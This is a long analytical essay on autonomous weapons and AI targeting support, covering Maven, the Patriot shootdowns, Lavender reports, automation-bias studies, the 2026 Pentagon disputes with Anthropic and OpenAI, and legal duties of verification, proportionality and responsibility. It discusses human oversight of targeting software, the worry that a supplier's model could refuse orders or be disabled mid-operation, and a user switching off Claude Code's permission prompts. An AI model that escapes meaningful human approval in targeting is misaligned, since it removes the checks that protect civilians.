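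The Maven Smart System shows how hard it would be to apply the proposal. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described Maven to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* as a dashboard for senior commanders. It combines open and classified information about enemy forces and may generate increasingly specific recommendations. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, a status that normally brings long-term funding. According to CSIS, its makers built it for intelligence and targeting, and it cannot yet direct thousands of drones in real time.

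Maven would stay outside the CSIS definition as long as people approve each strike and pass on the order. But that definition, like paragraph 25, depends on what a system can do, and the approval step may be only a setting. If engineers could connect Maven to launchers and remove that step in an afternoon, the Pentagon might have to treat its main command network as an autonomous weapon.

CSIS also goes beyond its own definition when it says the directive should cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". Programs that schedule tanker aircraft, translate intercepted calls or forecast cloud cover can all lead to a kill. If officials had to put all of these through a weapons review, they would either delay useful tools for months or stop reading the files closely.

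Horowitz prefers separate terms for autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. He points out that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while the law of war and other Pentagon guidance govern the commander's decision to use force. Leaving Maven out of the directive therefore exempts it from some testing and approval, but the commander must still follow the law of war.

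The CSIS definition is probably worth adopting if it omits the broader sentence and applies only to software that can send an order to a weapon without a person's approval. It would then cover the server that fires rockets but not the translator. It would not address the case of the officer with 40 launchers, because her clicks count as human intervention however little thought she gives them.

### A minute at the Patriot console

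On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

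The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly plane coming home. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

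On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and it fired when headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. Headquarters apparently did not mean the order as permission to fire.

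The crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, did approve their target. But almost everything they knew came from the radar that had misidentified the plane as a missile. The only other evidence was the unanswered identification query, which was consistent with either a missile or a friendly plane with a broken transponder. Even with five minutes to decide, the crew might have learned nothing new from their screen.

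### Maven's pace and the Lavender reports

Air defence is a hard case because the crew may die if they hesitate. Officers working through a list of ground targets usually have more time, unless the list is very long.

Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported in February 2024 that a soldier using Maven could approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. She also reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and around 30% in snow. The software has very likely improved since then. Still, those soldiers were spending less time on each target while using a tool that was less accurate than they were.

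The most serious allegations concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army had approved wide use of the system after checking a sample of several hundred cases and finding it right about 90% of the time.

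The Israeli army denied this. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that army rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has published an audit of the system's logs. If a 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked 3,700 of them wrongly. However, the sample may not have been typical, and the army did not attack everyone on the list. The reported check would have caught hardly any of these errors. An officer could have noticed that a supposed militant was a woman, but would have approved a male teacher with the wrong phone number. Officers who followed the army's rules would have had to check much more. Records of how long each review took and which sources the analyst opened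 could settle most of the dispute.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants initially identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

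People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own judgment also affected how much they relied on it. The participants were ordinary members of the public with nobody's life at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how often trained officers rely on AI too much. They do suggest that a short introductory course could make an officer more likely to trust AI too much than no course would.

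A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested professionals, though in medicine. After 20 hours of training in using AI, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. The doctors given flawed advice scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those given sound advice, despite having more than 12 minutes per case, training in evaluating AI output critically, and the freedom to ignore the advice.

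*Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported in September 2025 on a US Air Force experiment in which software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while a human staff needed about 16 minutes to produce three. A general involved said not all of the software's plans were viable. Someone therefore has to find the bad ones, and if checking a plan takes as long as writing one, most of the time saved is lost.

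Recent operations vary widely in how much people can check the targets that software proposes. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, the drones could prioritise targets and keep flying after losing their signal, but Just Security reports that operators still picked the final targets on their screens. A bomber parked on a military airfield is easy to recognise, so those operators could compare the proposed target with what they saw. In the 2026 war with Iran, the American military said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That assurance does not cover how long they spend on each target or how often they reject one.

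Horowitz worries most about senior leaders who consult an AI system about a campaign. Soldiers who operate weapons have procedures, training and strong incentives to get things right, but these don't necessarily apply to those leaders. Schneider answered with an example from his own work. Claude Code, a programming tool, kept asking him for permission to act, and he kept pressing "two" to grant it until he found a setting that stopped the questions. Nothing went wrong, and people learn to stop checking from experiences like this.

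### What approval needs

A simple model shows when approval makes a difference. Suppose a share *e* of the software's proposals are wrong. The reviewer rejects a share *d* of the wrong proposals and a share *f* of the right ones. The share of wrong targets among those approved is then:

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If *d* and *f* are equal, the formula reduces to *e*, so the approved list has the same share of errors as the proposed list. The table applies the formula to 1,000 invented proposals, of which 100 are wrong.

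| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Rejects one in five, with no way to tell which are wrong | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Catches half of the errors | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |
| Catches nine-tenths of the errors | 90 | 45 | 1.2% |

The second reviewer refuses 200 targets, but the strikes that go ahead are no more accurate than if she had approved everything. To make them more accurate, she needs **independent information**, meaning evidence that does not share the software's mistake. If Lavender marked a man because of his phone, checking the phone data again adds little, but an informant who knows him might help. The Patriot crew needed a report from another radar or from the air base.

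A person who approves targets proposed by software needs time to assess the information about each one. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 proposals in under six hours. At five minutes each, it takes 83 hours, so an army that wants the strikes done in a day has to find more reviewers or accept fewer strikes. In missile defence, people never have five minutes, so they have to do most of their checking before they switch the system on.

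Finally, the reviewer must have **a real chance to refuse**. Even with enough time and evidence, she may approve nearly everything if her commander expects 80 targets an hour, if she must justify refusals in writing but not approvals, or if the strike goes ahead when she doesn't answer. The pressure is greater when the target is thought to be an incoming missile, because a crew that wrongly holds its fire may die within a minute.

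An army could measure much of this. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. In exercises, officers could similarly add known false targets to the list while reviewers work at their usual pace with their usual information. The share of false targets that reviewers reject is an estimate of *d*. A lawyer could learn more from this estimate than from a statement that a human approved every strike.

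### "Fully autonomous weapons" in a contract

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic had the right to restrict the military's use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

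In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would accept this with two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In a public refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive (Amodei, 2026) defined the latter as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that they might prove critical for defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and proper oversight did not yet exist.

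The contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion. The directive does not use that term, which could be broader than Amodei's because warfare includes the software at headquarters as well as the weapon.

If Claude chose the launchers and sent the orders to fire, while an officer had 30 seconds to veto each one, the directive would probably define the arrangement as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, provided the whole arrangement counts as a weapon system. It is doubtful whether Amodei's wording would cover it, because the officer is not out of the loop "entirely". If Claude only ranked the 40 launchers for an officer to approve, neither exception would apply. Amodei wrote that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational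 planning, and he did not object. The company therefore drew the same line as the official definitions, and that line did not depend on how carefully anyone checked Claude's suggestions.

The exception also did not block anything the Pentagon is known to have wanted. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Horowitz called the quarrel needless for that reason, though he agreed with Anthropic about the limits of language models.

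The Pentagon feared that a supplier could interfere. After the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, officials believed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude. An under secretary wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argued more generally that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument about who should decide, and a better definition of autonomy would not have answered it.

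### What OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The published contract language is weaker, because it allows use for "all lawful purposes" and says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

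The condition matters because the directive requires human judgment, not "human control", a term American diplomats rejected in Geneva a few weeks later. The clause, read literally, may therefore forbid nothing that the directive allows. A court might read "control" more loosely, but OpenAI would have to persuade it to do so.

OpenAI also said that its contract held the Pentagon to the policies in force at signing, including the 2023 directive. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, disagree because the published text mentions the directive's testing rules as a fact and contains no promise to keep following the existing rules if they change. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court read a similar phrase about "applicable" regulations as including future ones.

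Howard and Versweyveld's argument from the wording is strong. Their further argument, that a government cannot sign away its power to make laws, is weaker, because a customer can always agree to do less than the law permits, as the Pentagon had done with Anthropic. The question took on practical importance in June, when the White House ordered the department to update the directive. If Howard and Versweyveld are right, loosening the directive would also loosen the contract.

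OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices such as drones, its staff stay involved, and it keeps control of its safety filters. Horowitz has some sympathy for the first limit, since a weapon that must work under jamming can't depend on a distant data centre. But he goes too far in saying that a cloud system almost by definition can't power an autonomous weapon. The directive's definition doesn't require a weapon to lack a data link, and a remote model could send orders over the same link a pilot would use.

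Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* makes a similar objection, citing reports that battlefield drones can already operate through networks that include cloud data centres. It also cites a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's filters could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before the strike. If so, OpenAI can see what its model proposes but cannot tell whether the approval that follows is meaningful.

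### Two designations in court

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In late August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, finding it to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.

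On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old ones. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition depends on the company's actions, not its motives.

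Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Her reading fits the list of verbs better, but any army could reasonably share the majority's worry about a model that refuses orders during an operation.

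The appeals court based its ruling on Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses, so it did not need to decide what a fully autonomous weapon is. Anthropic would still have lost if its exception had used the directive's exact definition.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Judge Lin's ruling. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

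## Whether a machine may make legal assessments

An officer who approves an attack on a rocket launcher she sees on a screen must first decide whether the attack is legal. When a munition finds the launcher by itself, nobody makes that decision about that particular launcher just before the strike. Either someone made it earlier, in general terms, or the munition's software made part of a decision that the law assigns to people. Lawyers disagree about which of these happens, and about whether software may make any part of that decision.

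### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian property or anything under special protection, such as a hospital. The duty is also part of customary law.

Sari divides the duty into four parts. Suppose a patrol reports a rocket launcher behind a farm. The attacker must gather information, for example from drone pictures. He must judge how reliable the information is, since the pictures may be a day old. He must classify the object legally, because a launcher is a military objective and a milk tanker normally isn't. Finally, he must confirm that his target is the launcher in the pictures, a step Sari calls individuation.

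The duty requires attackers to try to confirm that their targets are military, but not to succeed. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, one draft said that attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic, absolute obligation, and the conference agreed to require only what is feasible. States still differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty.

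The duty also continues until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved, so staff have to keep reviewing their target lists.

### Sari's argument

Sari's argument about autonomous weapons runs as follows:

1. The duty applies to the particular object that the attacker will strike. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher and not, in the Lieber Institute version of the argument, an ice-cream van.
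2. If the weapon selects the target, there is no particular object to confirm when people activate it.
3. People therefore cannot complete the duty at activation. They can classify a type of target, build the profile and set the confidence that a match must reach, but the last part has to come later.
4. At that point, only the machine is there to do it.
5. So either a machine may lawfully perform part of the assessment, or every autonomous weapon is unlawful.

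The first step has good support. In the 2005 *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik, the defence could not rely on the possibility that enemy forces were somewhere in the Old Town. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. Norway's manual likewise requires planners to locate "the right person".

Sari concludes that machines may do part of the work of legal assessment. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two international lawyers, argued in 2016 that they may not, because the law requires attackers to exercise discretion and automated systems cannot do so. Their argument would make even ships' defence guns like Phalanx illegal. The ICRC does not go that far. In August 2026 it called the Geneva draft a sufficient basis for negotiating rules to regulate these weapons, which would make little sense if all of them were already unlawful.

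### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the premise that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. These determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but they may not decide whether an object is a military objective.

Since the weapon acts alone after activation, people must make their legal assessments before then. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. At that moment, the user must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The treaty rules on landmines are a precedent, since several of them apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

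Sari replies that nobody can separate the technical tasks from the legal ones so neatly, because collecting sensor data and comparing it with a profile is part of what Article 57 requires. He also finds a tension in the ICRC's position. The ICRC says attackers must keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. If the attack begins at activation, this work has to continue while the munition is flying, and only the machine can do it in a munition that selects its own targets.

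His charge of inconsistency is weaker on another point. The Lieber Institute article says the ICRC rejects classifying objects as military in advance, but leaves out an exception. The ICRC allows it "to some extent" for objects that are military by nature, and it wants autonomous weapons limited to those targets.

The ICRC's own standard is very demanding. Its duty to ensure that all possible strikes are lawful, read literally, resembles the "shall ensure" wording that states rejected in the 1970s, though limiting the duty to foreseeable changes softens it. An operator's assessment of a target at activation also degrades the longer the system operates and the further it ranges, as Ireland told the United Nations meeting of 31 August.

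### Verifying a target nobody has picked out

Sari is right that no target has been singled out when a weapon is activated, but a commander can still have verified whatever it goes on to strike. If a customs officer opens all 200 crates in a locked warehouse and finds only coffee, she has verified any crate a robot later carries out, even though she could not have said which one it would take. Similarly, a commander who knows that every vessel in a closed stretch of sea is an enemy warship has verified whichever one a torpedo finds. The ICRC's demand about all possible strikes amounts to requiring that commanders verify every potential target in this way.

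Such certainty is easier to achieve for objects that are military by nature. The ICRC points out that a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, whereas one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

But certainty about the category is not enough. The Protocol also requires that destroying the object offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Destroying a tank that its crew abandoned months ago, and that villagers now use to store firewood, may offer none. The software may also mistake a tractor for a tank, however confident the commander is about tanks in general. She therefore needs to know what else is in the area. Sari's argument holds in open country with traffic, where she cannot know this because new crates keep arriving.

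A person is sometimes present as well as the machine. The ICRC reports that people supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. If a supervisor sees which aircraft a gun has selected, recognises it as hostile and lets the gun fire, she has confirmed the target herself, even though the gun needed no input from her. She can do this only if she has enough time and information.

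So only some autonomous weapons force a choice between letting the machine make legal assessments and using the weapon illegally. One example is a munition that searches open country while out of contact with its operator, which is the kind that worries most state delegations.

### Is matching a profile an assessment?

Perhaps even that munition only carries out an assessment that people have already made. A speed camera photographs every car travelling above 60 kilometres an hour, but nobody thinks it has interpreted the traffic laws, because legislators chose the limit and the camera only measures speed. The radar-hunting Harpy is fairly similar, because it measures the hostile signal itself.

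The comparison is weaker for the SPICE-250 bomb, because nobody wrote down the visual features that its software has learned to use as proxies. Sari notes that if the software also adjusts its own profiles or thresholds, the line between applying a legal classification and remaking it blurs.

Fixing the profile also doesn't settle how far to trust a match. Suppose software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 2% of lorries for launchers (both figures are invented). The table shows the results of searching two areas that each contain five launchers.

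| Lorries in the area | Correct matches expected | Wrong matches expected | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 92% |
| 400 | 4.5 | 8 | 36% |

In the second area, a match would fail even Norway's standard. The munition is the same in both areas, but the traffic differs, and a person can find that out before launch while the munition may have no way to take it into account. Sari assigns the judgment of reliability at least partly to the machine, because it compares each object with its profile to a set level of confidence. But people make most of that judgment when they decide in which areas that level is good enough, and their decision no longer holds if a convoy of lorries enters the area.

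The Protocol adds that attackers must presume civilian status in case of doubt. Some lawyers think only a human mind can doubt. Sari answers that a weapon applies the presumption if it does not fire when its confidence is below a set level. That is reasonable if the confidence figure is accurate, but recognition software can assign high confidence to its identification of an object unlike anything in its training data.

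Article 57 is addressed to those who plan or decide on an attack, and does not specify what tools they may use. Sari also relies on the French version, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", which he says is not confined to natural persons. The French wording is weak support, since it could include a government or an army without including a machine.

The two sides divide the work in much the same way: people classify a type of target, and the weapon finds an example. They differ most over places with many civilian objects. The ICRC would bar the weapon from these places unless every foreseeable strike would be lawful, whereas Sari would allow it if the machine sorted targets well enough. Other things being equal, he would require human checks where they are feasible and more reliable. But he would let a capable machine perform all four parts of the duty if the military disadvantage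 of a human check far outweighed the protection it added.

An army could exploit this by buying munitions with no radio link and then calling human checks infeasible. William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer whom Sari cites, partly answers this problem by saying that the army should use a crewed mission if it can fulfil the duty and an autonomous one cannot.

### Proportionality is harder

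A sensor can be wrong about whether an object is a rocket launcher, but the question has a right answer. Reasonable commanders may disagree about whether four civilian deaths are excessive for destroying that launcher, because the judgment depends on how much weight they give to the deaths and to the launcher's destruction.

Sari argues that the rule on proportionality applies only once the weapon has chosen its target, because nobody can estimate the harm or the advantage without knowing the target and its surroundings. The ICRC again wants the user to assess every possible strike at activation. The user need not know which target the weapon will choose, but can't average the expected harm across the possible targets. Suppose a munition may find any one of ten radars. Nine stand in empty desert and the tenth is beside a school with 30 people inside. On average, a strike puts three people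 at risk, which might look tolerable for an important radar, but a strike on the tenth could kill all 30. Under the ICRC's approach, the user would have to exclude that radar before launch.

The advantage can change too. Suppose a commander launches the munition at two o'clock to clear the way for an air raid at three, and headquarters cancels the raid at half past two. The radar is still a military objective and the munition still recognises it correctly, but its sensors cannot detect that the raid was cancelled. Destroying the radar now achieves much less, so civilian harm that was acceptable at two o'clock may be excessive.

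A commander could do the weighing in advance by setting a limit, such as no strike if the munition detects more than two civilians nearby. The machine would then only have to count civilians. Armies have used such numbers, but mainly to decide who must approve an attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defense secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. A fixed limit works best when the weapon strikes soon after launch and the value of the target is unlikely to change. Sari cites the Italian lawyer Daniele Amoroso, who similarly thinks that calculating proportionality in advance is adequate only for planned missions by weapons that cannot loiter.

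### Return to a human, delegate or disengage

If some duties arise after activation, designers have three ways to meet them. Suppose the munition has found a radar with a car parked beside it.

It can **return the decision to a human** by sending pictures to an officer and waiting. She may know that the raid has been cancelled or that the car belongs to the radar's crew. This takes time and needs a working link, which the enemy will try to jam. The Lieber Institute article calls it "operationally self-defeating", which is true of missile defence but exaggerated for a radar that will probably still be there in five minutes. If the officer chooses the target herself, the strike is no longer autonomous under paragraph 25.

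The designers can **delegate the assessment**, so that the software decides whether attacking the radar is worth the risk to anyone who may be in the car. The weapon then stays fast and needs no communications link. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the value judgments that proportionality requires. Better software would not fully solve the problem, because engineers need correct answers to test it against, and commanders do not agree on what counts as excessive harm.

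The munition can instead **disengage** whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Nobody then has to weigh lives against a radar during the flight, and the technical demands are lower. But the rule protects civilian property as well as people, so the munition would have to abandon the attack because of the empty car, and an enemy could protect every radar by parking a car next to it. The munition also has to detect the car, so a seeker that only detects radio signals would need a camera and software to recognise civilian objects, which brings back some of the problems of identification.

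A designer can combine these, for instance by having the munition call an officer when it detects a car and abort the attack if she does not answer. This is probably the best arrangement for a slow search, although jamming would block many of the calls and cause the munition to abort those attacks.

### "Assessment of legal obligations by a human"

The Geneva drafts addressed the issue in a single clause. In the December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE (2025) wanted states to operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", with particular reference to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The June 2026 draft kept the clause.

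According to Sari, the clause may mean that a person must answer for the assessment but need not perform every part of it, or that only a person may perform it. He considers only the first reading tenable, because the second would outlaw every weapon that the draft set out to regulate. He overstates the effect of the second reading. It would outlaw most long searches over open country, but the commander with the closed stretch of sea could satisfy it, and so could an attentive supervisor.

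The wording seems to have loosened in the last week of the talks. Human Rights Watch described the draft wording, by then in paragraph 36, as ensuring that a human "can assess" compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations. It lists the ethical considerations among the later deletions but not the legal assessment, so some version of the legal assessment probably remains.

States gave only indirect guidance on whether the report allows software to determine that an object is a military objective. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the passages on control set no new standard, which fits the permissive reading. So does the chair's summary of the March session, which records broad recognition that compliance does not always require direct or real-time control. Bangladesh leaned toward a stricter reading in the debate on the definition, saying that human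 control "should not end with defining a category of targets" and should extend to specific targets. None of these statements settles the question, so a government that allows software to make this determination and one that forbids it can probably both claim to follow the report.

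## Who is responsible for what the weapon does

Suppose a commander authorises a loitering munition to destroy one rocket launcher within ten square kilometres and one hour. While within all its limits, the munition strikes an ambulance, killing the driver, a medic and two patients. The enemy uses the same model of truck for rocket launchers and ambulances, and the ambulance's painted red cross does not show up on the munition's infrared seeker. A soldier who knowingly fires on an ambulance commits a war crime, but nobody aimed at this one. Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible for deaths like these when the weapon is sufficiently autonomous.

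### The responsibility gap

The argument has two premises: we can fairly blame people only for what they could control and foresee, and some weapons will act in ways nobody could foresee. In those cases, no designer, commander or operator meets the conditions for blame. A machine cannot be to blame either, so nobody is responsible.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias based the first premise on how people already treat ordinary objects. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions give users control by telling them what a device will do. Matthias thought this arrangement fails for learning machines because they change their own behaviour after leaving the factory. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half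 an hour. Its maker could not have predicted this, and a machine that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some mistakes.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war. He imagined a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and a machine that really makes its own choices can make ones they never intended. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice to bomb these soldiers. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer in a way that moved people to pity.

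Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but understand too little to be fully responsible themselves. He thinks a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these machines would be wrong.

The second premise fits existing weapons poorly. Sparrow accepts that they resemble long-range artillery, whose users take responsibility for shells that go astray. The munition hit the ambulance because its software confused two similar trucks, not because it had a motive of its own, and engineers can look for that kind of error. Matthias dismisses statistics in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But people are often to blame for taking a known risk. A builder who knows that one scaffold in fifty collapses is at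 fault for sending workers up, even though he cannot tell which one will fall.

The premise fits better if a weapon keeps learning during an attack. The ICRC (2026) thinks such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal.

A commander who launches a weapon she cannot predict usually knows this. She controlled the decision to launch, and she may be at fault for it in the way a drunk driver is at fault for getting into the car. Sparrow could answer that this makes her guilty of taking a risk, not of the killing. If the weapon had passed thorough tests, he could add, she may not be guilty even of that. But in that case the deaths look like an accident, which he allows for. His condition rules out only weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible, so a weapon that rarely surprises careful users would satisfy it.

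Human mistakes can leave a similar gap. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller rejects the accountability argument by comparing human mistakes with those involving autonomous weapons. He has a point, but the Kunduz investigators could ask everyone involved what they had believed and why. Investigators cannot question an autonomous weapon, so they depend on whatever its designers made it record.

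Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would give the victims' families somebody to hold to account, and a defence minister who had accepted it might insist on better testing. Still, accepting blame for what a machine does would not make the minister guilty of it.

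### Intent, knowledge and subordinates

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge unless the rules for a particular crime provide otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted such awareness as requiring near certainty, so it is not enough that a commander saw a risk and accepted it.

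The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, it held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Crootof (2016) likewise treats war crimes in *War torts* as requiring wilful action, which for some crimes can include recklessness. She expects autonomous weapons to cause serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and thinks nobody should be convicted in those cases.

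Suppose each mission with the munition has a 2% chance of hitting an ambulance. The commander of one mission knows only of a small risk, but a general who approves 200 should expect about four ambulances to be hit, with a 98% chance of at least one. The general would probably not be guilty of intentionally directing an attack at a medical vehicle, though a prosecutor could argue that the general knew a hit would happen in the ordinary course of events. The crime requires intentionally directing the attack at the vehicle, and some mistakes are almost certain in any long bombing campaign. The general's knowledge matters more to the separate crime of launching an attack while knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. SIPRI (2022) includes knowledge of excessive harm among the grounds for prosecuting people who develop or use these weapons.

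Command responsibility may seem an easier way to establish liability. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Proving that a commander should have known is much easier than proving intent.

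But Human Rights Watch (2015) says the doctrine requires a crime, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind. The commander therefore has no subordinate's crime to prevent, and punishing the munition afterwards would achieve nothing. The doctrine still applies between people. If an operator deliberately sends the munition down a hospital's evacuation route, his commander can be liable for letting him do it.

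### Who answers for the ambulance

The **operator** launched the munition as ordered and had no radio link to it afterwards. To convict him of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show that he knew it would hit an ambulance or, in a court that accepts recklessness, that he knew of a serious risk and ignored it. If he had only an order and a map, he probably did nothing wrong.

The commander is more exposed to prosecution because she chose the area and the time. Suppose she received a message that morning about patients leaving a hospital by that road, and launched the weapon without reading it. The ICC could not convict her for carelessness. A national court might convict her of manslaughter, and a court martial might find that she had neglected her duty, which under American military law can be an offence even if she was only negligent. If she had read every message and had good reason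 to think the road was empty, those charges would probably fail too.

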